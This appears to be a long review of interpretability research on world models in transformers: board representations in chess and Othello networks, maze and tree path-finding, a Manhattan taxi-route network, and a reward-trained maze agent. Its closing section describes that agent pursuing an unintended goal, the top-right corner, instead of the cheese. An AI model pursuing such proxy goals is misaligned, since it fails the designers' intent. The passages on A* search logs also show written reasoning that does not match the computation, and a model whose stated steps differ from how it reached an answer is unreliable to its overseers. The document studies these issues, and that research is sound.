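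Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on six collections of chess games and found that none always made legal moves. An opponent that chose its moves to force illegal replies succeeded in at least 97% of attempts against the networks trained on random games. The most robust networks were trained on the 16 million Lichess games that Karvonen used. When these networks were trained with ordinary next-token prediction, the opponent succeeded in about 39% of attempts if play began with an opening from the training data, and in 86% if it began with 60 random moves. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, even though they failed in many other positions.

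Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board read by a probe has little causal connection with the network's moves. When the opponent instead tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible, it forced far fewer illegal moves. In most of the networks, the illegal moves it did force were usually illegal on the probe's board too, so errors in that board could not explain them. They also calculated which changes to the final activations would most improve the probe and which would most improve the predicted move, and found that the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

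These results are weaker evidence against Karvonen's interpretation than they first appear. The probes took their input from the last layer. In Othello, Hazineh and colleagues could read the board almost perfectly from that layer, but only edits in the middle layers changed the moves. Karvonen edited earlier layers, and the moves changed as predicted. The probes also used fixed colours instead of "mine" and "yours", and two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular in any case. The illegal moves are harder to reconcile with Karvonen's interpretation, but a network can represent the board almost correctly and still choose an illegal move, because it must also apply the rules to that board and may partly rely on other cues.

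Balogh and Jelasity trained half of their networks to report the board by adding a board probe to the training objective, but this made almost no difference to soundness. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) takes this approach further, with a benchmark that trains networks to output the complete state of the game after every move. The benchmark can show which designs can keep track of a chessboard, but a board found inside such a network would not count as emergent.

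## How the Othello board is computed, and where the computation fails

Othello-GPT stores a board and uses it to predict moves, but probes and edits do not explain how it computes that board from a list of moves. Replaying the game would take up to 60 steps in sequence, too many for a network with eight layers. The network also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because an attention head can read from earlier positions only what they had computed by the end of the previous layer. If the network finishes each board at layer 5, layer 6 is the first that can read the previous board, and by then the new board is already finished. A reader makes this argument in a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), and concludes that the network has to work from partly computed boards that are probably right.

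### Local rules in single neurons

Lin and colleagues suspect that the network computes the board from many independent rules, each confined to a few squares, but they could not rule out a compact general algorithm running alongside the rules. Their evidence comes from the 2,048 neurons that follow the attention heads in each layer of Othello-GPT. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and, when active, adds a fixed direction to the stream. They number the layers from 0 to 7 and name each square by a row letter and a column number, which also starts at 0.

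Neuron 421 in layer 1 responds when the latest move is A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, the two squares below it. A neuron in layer 0 suppresses it if B4 is empty. When neuron 421 responds, it pushes the stored state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is reasonable because a disc on A4 often captures the discs below it. But the move may have captured discs along the row or a diagonal instead, leaving B4 or C4 as "mine". The neuron responds anyway, and later layers have to correct the error. The rule also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Lin and colleagues saw the stored state of many squares change back and forth through layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if the network combines many rules that are each sometimes wrong.

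The neurons that turn the board into legal moves are easier to describe. The board has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each a line from an empty square through "yours" discs to a "mine" disc. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that score above 0.99 cover 75.2% of the patterns, and neurons that score above 0.9 cover 90.6%.

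Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, though it changed the probabilities for other squares far less (0.03%). Removing one in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15%. Lin and colleagues think the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, since every legal move is equally likely in random games.

### Copying colours from earlier moves

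Neurons process each move in the sequence separately, so attention heads must bring in information from earlier moves. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes that the heads copy each square's colour from the partly computed boards at those moves. Most heads attend either to positions an even number of moves back, where the same player is to move, or to positions an odd number back. Their attention hardly varies from game to game and generally weakens with distance. Each head therefore computes something close to a fixed weighted average of earlier boards, in which a move that flipped the square counts most.

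Maar gives an example in which black captured the disc on D3 at move 16. At move 18, the early layers still represented it as white. At move 19, attention in layer 1 drew mostly on the capture at move 16 and corrected the colour. A neuron in the same layer then recorded that move 19 had flipped the disc again.

Maar measured how much of the attention layers' computation this account explains by keeping only the parts of the residual stream that encode "mine", "yours" and "flipped", plus the average activations. The board that a probe decoded from the attention output then matched the board decoded from the normal output on 81.8% of occupied squares. Maar calls the account a rough approximation.

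A second experiment failed to show that single neurons carry out readable rules for flipping discs. Maar listed rules of the form "this many discs flip in this direction, up to this square" and matched neurons to them. For each move, Maar then replaced every neuron in a layer with its average value, except those whose rules applied. If the matched neurons did the flipping, the remaining network should have flipped the right discs. It did no better than with all the neurons replaced, except in later layers, where many neurons had been left in place. Maar takes this as mild evidence against readable single-neuron rules, but notes that the code may have a bug. The experiment also removed any neurons that correct the errors of others, so it is weaker evidence against a large set of overlapping rules than against a set of separate ones.

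### Turning neurons into readable rules

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. They limited each tree to four questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. They then turned each branch that leads to high activation into a rule and joined each neuron's rules with "or".

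One rule in their paper requires C0 to be empty, D1 to be "yours" and E2 to be "mine":

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | empty | any | any |
| D | any | yours | any |
| E | any | any | mine |

A disc on C0 would trap the one on D1, so the move is legal whatever is on the other six squares. A decision tree can establish this in four steps by checking that C0 is empty, that D1 is "yours", that E2 is not "yours", and that E2 is not empty. The last two results imply that E2 is "mine", so the software merges them into that single condition.

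If E2 becomes "yours", this rule no longer applies, but C0 is still legal if F3, the next square on the diagonal, is "mine". That case needs a separate rule with four conditions. A line of three trapped discs needs five conditions, which is more than these trees can test, so some of the neurons that the trees explain poorly may just follow longer rules.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the neurons do what their rules describe. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero and compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did.

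| Effect on the legal move | Neurons' own pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| The same, for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| Falls below 10%, for the same 48 squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own patterns, but the tenfold difference in the third row comes from a small minority of cases. For the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability about two-thirds of the time, so the network must have other ways to find it. A replacement test gives better evidence for the trees. When Singh and colleagues replaced the rule-like neurons across whole layers with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing those neurons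 sharply reduced its accuracy.

### Whether a patchwork can be a world model

These findings don't rule out a world model, because internal states that track the environment and affect the output count as one however the network computes them. Thousands of local rules could track the board accurately, and a single bad step could make even an elegant algorithm get it wrong. Some researchers do treat the findings as evidence against a world model. For example, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a bag of heuristics with a coherent world model.

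A large set of local checks also may not differ from an algorithm. Another comment on Lin and colleagues' post points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks when it runs. If a machine performed them all at once, an observer might not see an algorithm. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description generates the whole list of checks. There is such a description for the legal-move patterns. A line of n squares has (n − 1)(n − 2) patterns, counting both directions, which gives 42 for each of the 16 rows and columns, or 672. The diagonals add 364, for a total of 1,036. The pattern neurons therefore approximate the ordinary rule of Othello, written out case by case. Neuron 421 is different because its rule is wrong in predictable situations and has no known general form.

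The patchwork does produce a single representation of the board. Singh and colleagues erased the directions that encode each square's state from the activations after layer 5, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three states, so there was no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read.

The behaviour of the Othello network trained on random games is also consistent with it tracking the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether it predicted the same continuations after different openings that reach the same board, and it did well. It also went on to produce almost entirely legal games when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on championship games failed both tests, although its next moves were usually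 legal.

The 2025 paper makes a stronger case that networks trained on Othello don't build on the board when they learn a new task. Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled games. If a network's learning builds on the board, two games that reach the same board should get the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello and one with no earlier training both scored 0.70. The pretrained networks also tended to give similar labels to different boards that allow the same moves. In another test, a network of a different design (Mamba) learned to output the board. The boards it produced often had some squares wrong but the right legal moves.

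These results show that a network can play legally without readily using the whole board for a new task. They do not refute the evidence from edits that the original Othello-GPT represents the whole board. Further training may build mainly on the last layers, where the network has already turned the board into legal moves.

### Late moves and illegal moves

If the network computes the board with a patchwork of rules, it should fail where the board takes the most computation. Maar found that each layer's board is accurate up to a certain point in the game and then gets worse. This fits Cao and colleagues' earlier finding that the network gives more probability to illegal moves as the game goes on.

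Cao and colleagues also studied what happens inside the network when a game contains an illegal move. They distinguished moves to occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could tell these apart. The researchers then looked for a signal that needs no labelled examples. Let z_t be the activations after move t, and d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖ the distance they travel in one move. Cao and colleagues compared this distance with its mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t in legal games,

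g_t = −(d_t − μ_t)/σ_t,

and scored each move by the average of g over the four moves starting at t, minus its average over the four moves before. A high score means that the activations began to move less than usual.

The detector scored a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 76% for moves that trap no opposing discs and 60% for moves to occupied squares. It rose to about 75% overall when the researchers first decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a small number of active features. The detector needs the moves that follow, so it can't flag an illegal move as it is played. It may also be responding to unfamiliar input in general, because Othello-GPT's training games contained no illegal moves. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

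### One board for two games

Chawla and colleagues found that a network trained on two games largely reuses one board representation for both, as described earlier. The local rules conflict in their variant where only the outermost two discs of a trapped line flip, so the same moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network then has to distinguish the games only on the squares where the boards differ.

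Chawla and colleagues traced how it does this. Neurons in layer 4 add a strong signal on the squares where the two boards differ and almost none elsewhere. One attention head in layer 5 then makes the signal available to the rest of the network. The team steered this circuit in games that were still legal under both sets of rules, and measured the probability the network gave to moves that only one set allows. Without steering, 48% of that probability was on standard Othello's moves. This share rose to 68% when they steered one way and fell to 1% when they steered the other. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 left the share unchanged.

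Removing the circuit reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability of moves that are legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. This damage would largely not show up in a test of average legality.

The network did not always represent both boards. In a variant where trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, few games stay ambiguous, meaning legal under both the variant's rules and the standard ones, for long. Out of 20 million random games of this variant, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19 to be ambiguous at move 10. On longer ambiguous games, a probe recovered 99% of the standard board but only 67% of the variant's. Steering in layer 2 raised the variant's figure to 77%. The network treated these games as standard Othello early on, and preserving the variant's board would have done little to reduce its training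 loss.

### Rules that make the board editable

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, changed Othello's rules to find out when a network's board can be edited. They trained the same kind of transformer on standard Othello and three simpler games. In two of the simpler games, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and in two, discs never flip.

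After changing one disc in the network's activations, they measured how far the new prediction was from the correct one for the edited board (d_edit) and for the original board (d_orig), counting only squares whose legality had changed. Their index is

(d_orig − d_edit) / (d_orig + d_edit),

which is +1 if the edit works perfectly and −1 if the prediction still matches the original board. They edited along a linear probe's directions, and also with an "inverse map", a small network that learns to produce activations from a board. Probe skill in the table is the share of a simple baseline's errors that the probe avoids.

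| Rules | Probe skill | Edit with probe | Edit with inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

At +0.82, the prediction is about ten times closer to the answer for the edited board than to that for the original. The probe is most accurate in the last game, where editing fails completely. Without flips, the standard placement rule produces the same checkerboard every time, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. The network therefore doesn't need to store colour separately, and editing the colour doesn't change its predictions.

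Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern using causal states. A causal state is the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible predictions. They suggest that when the rules are complicated, few summaries simpler than the board are adequate. On this view, flipping leads Othello-GPT to combine its local rules into a board. For the standard game, edits again work best in the middle layers, which suggests that the model computes the board from the history and then uses the board to compute its output.

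The third game fits the explanation less well, because colour still affects which moves are legal there. The network may take colour directly from the move list as needed, since a disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it. An inverse map trained for a single point in the game did work, with an index of +0.86, so the failure is partly due to the code changing as the game proceeds.

### Using a map and making one

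Even if the network computed the board perfectly, that would not show what else it can do. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They give identical answers to every question about the map, including new ones. Both then receive reports that fully describe the connections in a new environment. One builds a new map from the reports and the other keeps using the old map, a difference that no questions about the first map could have revealed.

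Wu accepts that the edits to Othello-GPT show that it learned a board and uses it in prediction. The edits do not show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, because the board was produced by training, which had ended before researchers examined the network. MetaOthello does not settle this either, because its networks learned both games during training. A direct test would be to give a trained network games of an unfamiliar variant, without changing its weights, and check whether it starts to track the new board.

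## Maps and path-finding in transformers trained on routes

Wu's distinction between using a map and making one is relevant to transformers that solve mazes from text. The rules never change, but each prompt describes a new maze, so the network has to assemble the layout from the prompt.

### Gathering a maze into single positions

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers on mazes written out as lists. Each sequence gives the pairs of connected cells, such as "(1,2) <--> (1,3) ;", in random order, then the start and target cells, then the path between them, one cell at a time. These networks were trained only on mazes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, instead tested general-purpose language models and found that their maze-solving depended heavily on the input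 format.

The best network, with about 9.6 million parameters, produced exactly the right path in 82.4% of new six-by-six mazes. It reached the target in 99.2% of them, but sometimes by going through a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes for every possible wall on the activations at a single position, the token that marks the start of the path. The probes were most accurate at the second layer, at over 90%, although this includes walls on the outer edge, which are always present and therefore easy to predict. The network had gathered the maze into one vector before it produced the first step. This evidence is only correlational, and linear probes could not recover a map from some other networks that solved mazes well.

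Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, worked out how transformers gather a maze's connections, and then edited those connections. They studied two six-layer networks, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Some attention heads in the first layer attend from the semicolon that ends each connection to the two cell names, one and three tokens back, and copy both names into the semicolon's position. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, connected cells always have opposite colours. One of Stan's heads mostly copies cells of one colour and two others mostly copy cells of the other, so together they capture both ends of a connection.

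Spies and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Terry has one feature for each connection. Stan has a specific feature for each connection and also a general feature that is active at semicolons. This may explain why earlier edits along a single probe direction failed.

They opened a wall by setting the feature for the missing connection to a high value at every semicolon, and closed an opening by setting its feature to zero. In one example, Terry's path went through an opening that existed only in the edited activations. Opening walls generally worked better than closing openings. In Stan, opening walls worked 35% of the time and closing openings never worked. Stan's failures are weak evidence of an asymmetry, though, because the closing tests used connection lists longer than those in its training data, and Stan cannot solve mazes with such lists.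 Adding a connection directly to the activations avoids this limit, so Stan could use some maps that it could not have used as text.

The edits show that the networks use the stored connections. But the prompt states every connection, so storing one only requires joining two cell names, which takes much less computation than working out the Othello board.

### Working backwards from the goal

A network that has learned a map still needs a way to find routes on it. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, traced how a network finds a route in a simpler setting. Their mazes are trees with 16 nodes, where each node leads to at most two others. The prompt lists the edges, then a goal at the end of a branch, then the root. The network has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters. It gave the complete correct path for 99.7%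 of 15,000 new trees.

Going down from the root means choosing at every fork, whereas each node has only one parent, so the way up from the goal involves no choices. The network starts at the goal. In the first layer, the head copies each parent's name into the position of its child, and copies the goal into the last position of the prompt. Each later head can then look up the node most recently copied to the last position, find its parent and copy that too. Brinkmann and colleagues call these *deduction heads*. Suppose the correct path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9 → 12:

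| Layer | Node copied to the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12, the goal |
| 2 | 9, the parent of 12 |
| 3 | 7, the parent of 9 |
| 4 | 4, the parent of 7 |
| 5 | 1, the parent of 4 and the current node |

The climb has reached the current node, so the next step is 4. The sixth head has nothing left to climb and does something else.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head passes on only the identity of that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. Unlike ordinary patching, this test supports a claim about what information the heads pass on.

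One layer sets up the lookups and each of the others climbs one edge, so the last position can cover at most five edges. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the path from the goal. A probe recovered the partial paths with an F1 score of 92.8 out of 100. Replacing them had no effect on paths of up to four edges and little effect at five, but it substantially hurt performance on longer paths.

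The last two layers add a rule of thumb for hard cases. For each edge in the tree, except those from the current node to its children, they lower the child's score and raise the parent's. This lowers the scores of nodes at the ends of branches and leaves those in the middle of the tree about the same. If a child of the current node has children of its own, its score is raised but never lowered. The layers therefore favour moving to a node with children over moving to a dead end, which is a reasonable guess when the goal is far away.

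Backward chaining produces a plan, but it isn't search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, because only one path leads up from the goal and the network has no alternatives to compare. Joining partial paths is closer to search, because the network computes several fragments and uses the ones that connect. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list edges from the branch ends towards the root, although training used shuffled lists.

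### Writing the search out

A transformer can get around a depth limit by writing down intermediate steps, because it runs all its layers again for each new token. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies this for the same tree task, with one-layer transformers that write out the path from goal to root and then reverse it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether written steps accurately show a network's search.

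They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 30-by-30 mazes, each with a log of the A\* search algorithm and the resulting path. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of steps from the start to cell n and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal. A cell that is three steps from the start, four columns from the goal and two rows from it has f = 3 + 6 = 9. The log records every cell that the algorithm adds to the list or finishes with. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a checker that replays a network's log and rejects it at the first illegal operation, or if it leads to a different path from the network's answer.

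They also trained networks on swapped logs, so that each maze came with a real A\* log for some other maze. These are the results on new mazes of the kind used in training:

| Training mazes | Training logs | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | none | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | matching | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | matching | 56.2% | 81.1% |
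| Randomly placed walls | swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

When the network was trained on matching logs, 2.3% of its correct paths in the first kind of maze and 18.9% in the second followed an invalid log. In a separate experiment with problems longer than any in training, 48.2% of correct paths followed an invalid log. Training on swapped logs did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it greatly. Of two networks trained on random-wall mazes, the one with swapped logs found 95.4% of paths in unfamiliar, cave-like mazes, compared with 62.1% for the one with matching logs. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the matching-log network's accuracy on random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while its share of valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

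A network can evidently find the path without a relevant log, so a plausible log is poor evidence of how it found its answer. Networks trained on matching logs may still use them. The checker rejects a log for a single error, even if the log runs to thousands of tokens, so 97.7% indicates a close imitation of A\*. A more direct test of whether these networks use their logs would be to alter a log halfway through and see whether the path changes. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude only that such tokens need not have an interpretable meaning. It is unclear why irrelevant logs help. They may provide spare positions for computation, as the commas do in Brinkmann and colleagues' network.

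### The streets of Manhattan

The maze and tree networks receive their map in the prompt. In the 2024 work that also tested Othello networks, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer could learn one fixed map from routes alone. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N NW E". They trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes computed after randomly changing the street lengths, and one on random walks. The last two each had 1.5 billion parameters.

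All three models did well on the usual tests. The next turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. A linear probe recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a map. In their example, Connect Four is played on a board with 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They therefore tested longer continuations, as they did with Othello openings that reach the same board. Their *compression* score uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. They sample continuations from the network after one route, and the pair passes if the network gives every turn in them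 a probability above 1% after the other route. The score is the share of pairs that pass, so a perfect map would score 1. The random-walk network scored 0.50 and the other two 0.10 or less.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. A program traced 6,400 routes, using real streets wherever it could. When a route took an impossible turn, the program added the false street that let the route continue furthest. The random-walk network's map was full of streets that pointed the wrong way or crossed over others. For comparison, the researchers took valid routes and relabelled random turns to match the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network did not simply have a good map and make occasional mistakes when writing out routes.

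Detours caused further failures. With 75% probability at each turn, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it rated least likely. The random-walk network then produced valid routes only 51% of the time, and the other networks produced none.

### A faithful map in the same network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections:

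u_v = c_v − c̄.

The direction u_v represents that intersection in the network. Comparing new activations at layer 18 of 48 with these averages identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

They then tested whether the network uses the code. Suppose a taxi is at X, one turn from its destination, and T is another intersection one turn from the same destination, but in a different direction. At layer 11, they changed the activations h to

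h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X.

If the network now acts as though the taxi were at T, it should choose the turn that leads from T to the destination. In 200 such cases, it did so 93.0% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8.0% with the codes of random intersections. Across all the cases the researchers could construct, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of intersections.

To have a map, a network must store how places connect as well as codes for the places themselves. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code of one intersection, gave the network a turn, and measured which of 4,516 intersection codes increased most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They had averaged away the rest of the prompt, so the answer could not come from a particular route. In a separate test on ordinary rides, linear probes identified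 the next intersection 89.2% of the time from intersections left out of the probes' training.

The two street tests don't always give the same result. In a smaller network, the steering score fell later in training while the probe score rose. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as sufficient, but not necessary, evidence that a network has stored the streets.

### Why the taxi still leaves the road

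The network updates its position from codes stored at earlier points in the ride instead of recomputing it from the whole list of turns. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those codes on rides of about 30 turns, they could identify the current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Erasing the codes for the earlier turns left the figure at 99.0%.

This running position is vulnerable to noise because the intersection codes overlap. Most of their variation fits into 244 of the network's 1,600 dimensions, and the angle between a code and its nearest neighbour averages 48°, a cosine of about 0.67. If the activations contain the true code with strength w, the neighbour also appears active, with strength 0.67w. When w is 400, noise has to add about 130 to the neighbour's reading for it to overtake the true code's, but when w is 171, the typical strength in the worst failures, about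 57 is enough.

Many such mix-ups don't immediately lead to an illegal turn. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the real one too. The codes from earlier in the ride can then restore the correct position. When the signal is weaker, the network may confuse intersections with different exits and choose an impossible turn.

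The signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides are like this, compared with 5.4% in the routes used to reconstruct the map. The share is higher because those routes had origins and destinations a median of 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. These states accounted for 57% of the rides that left the road.

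Beckmann and colleagues tested the explanation by adding the correct intersection's code after every turn:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Destinations reached despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

They also produced the failures on purpose. When they weakened the true code and added noise, the network chose illegal turns from states where it had the right position before. The repair supports their diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed with it, so a weak position code is not the only problem.

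### What the two sets of tests can establish

Vafa and colleagues' tests need only a network's output, so they apply to any design. They measure whether the network is reliable but cannot identify the cause of its errors. The program that draws the map turns every illegal turn into a false street, whatever caused it. The comparison with random errors rules out mistakes spread evenly over the routes, but the network's mistakes cluster in unusual states.

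The compression score has a similar problem, since low scores largely reflect what goes wrong during the long continuations. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network represented the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept pairs of 12-turn routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, although the shared intersection remained readable almost every time. A bad network can also score fairly well by making the same mistakes after both routes. Early in training, a smaller network scored 0.40 although only 1.8% of its long rides stayed on the road.

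The internal tests establish that the random-walk network stores most of the map and uses its position on it. They do not make the network a dependable navigator, and the repair relies on researchers supplying the true position. Nor do they rescue the other two networks, as these figures from both teams show:

| Training routes | Compression | Valid routes with 75% detours | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy |
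|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 51% | 99.6% |

Output tests and internal tests both show that the networks trained on shortest routes have poor maps. The dispute is about the random-walk network. Vafa and colleagues attributed its failures to its map, while Beckmann and colleagues trace them mainly to its sense of position. Smaller random-walk networks from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) fit Beckmann and colleagues' explanation. One of them, trained by ordinary next-token prediction, has a map about as accurate as the large network's but loses its position about a third as often, and 96.7% of its long rides stay on the road. This may be because it went through the training data six times instead of once.

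### A compass for the destination

A map and a position determine which turns are legal, but not which one to take. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate representation of the direction to the destination. They sorted ride states into 16 groups by compass bearing, averaged the activations in each, and combined the averages μ_b for bearings θ_b into two axes:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b.

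The angle of the activations in this plane gives the bearing of the destination, with a median error of 18° on new rides. When the researchers set the angle, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction over the next 12 turns, again with a median error of 18°.

For destinations 18 to 32 turns away, removing the plane reduced the share of rides that reached them from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of turns were still legal. Removing a random plane of the same size had no effect on either measure.

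The compass is an internal representation of a goal that guides behaviour, but it doesn't require planning or search, because a network can favour whichever legal turn points most nearly towards the destination without working out any later turns. The random-walk network normally takes indirect routes, like those it was trained on, and its successful rides in one test averaged 3.72 times the shortest distance. Subtracting a single direction from its activations made its routes more direct, cutting the average to 1.26 times the shortest distance, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%.

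The two networks trained on shortest routes also have a compass and follow an imposed bearing to within about 25°, even though most of their intersections cannot be decoded reliably.

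## Goal representations in a maze-solving agent

The taxi network's destination is given in its prompt, so its compass encodes a goal that someone supplied. An agent that learns from reward alone is given no destination, and it may learn to head for something its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues trained such an agent, a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) searched the mouse's activations for representations of its goals.

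The agent is a feedforward policy network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. The mouse it controls always starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The largest mazes fill a grid of 25 by 25 squares, and smaller ones have padding around them.

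Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching the cheese, which they always put somewhere in the top-right 5×5 area during training. When they put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner. Occasionally it settled in a different part of the maze. They also trained agents with smaller and larger cheese areas. When the cheese was always in the corner square, the agent learned to go to that square and ignored cheese anywhere else. Agents trained with larger areas found the cheese more often in new mazes, but they still relied on location until the area was quite large.

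The agent's pull towards the corner is more puzzling in the 5×5 version. When the cheese is always in the corner square, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward, as with the red doors that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. With a 5×5 area, a mouse that went to the corner and waited there would usually miss the cheese. Training therefore favoured cheese over the corner, and the agent learned to find the cheese in the training mazes, but it was still drawn to the corner.

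### Three distances that predict the choice

To find out when the agent goes for the cheese, Mini and colleagues looked at mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. They kept 5,239 random mazes that had such a square and had cheese outside the training area. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

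They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict whether the agent would go for the cheese. It was 82.4% accurate on held-out mazes using three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, both in steps and in a straight line. Increasing any of these distances made the agent less likely to go for the cheese.

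| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In an earlier post with the same title as the paper, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) describe one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour to collect cheese near the corner, and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. A fixed preference for either the cheese or the corner would not produce this pattern. Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals whose influence depends on the situation.

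The effect of straight-line distance is also surprising, because only the number of steps determines how soon the reward arrives. An agent that weighed up delayed rewards would have no use for the straight-line distance. Walls don't make the cheese harder to detect either, since the agent receives the whole maze at once. Straight-line distance still seems to matter, which suggests that nearby cheese attracts the mouse partly because it is close in the picture. The convolutional layers may contribute to this, since they pass information across the picture only a short way at a time.

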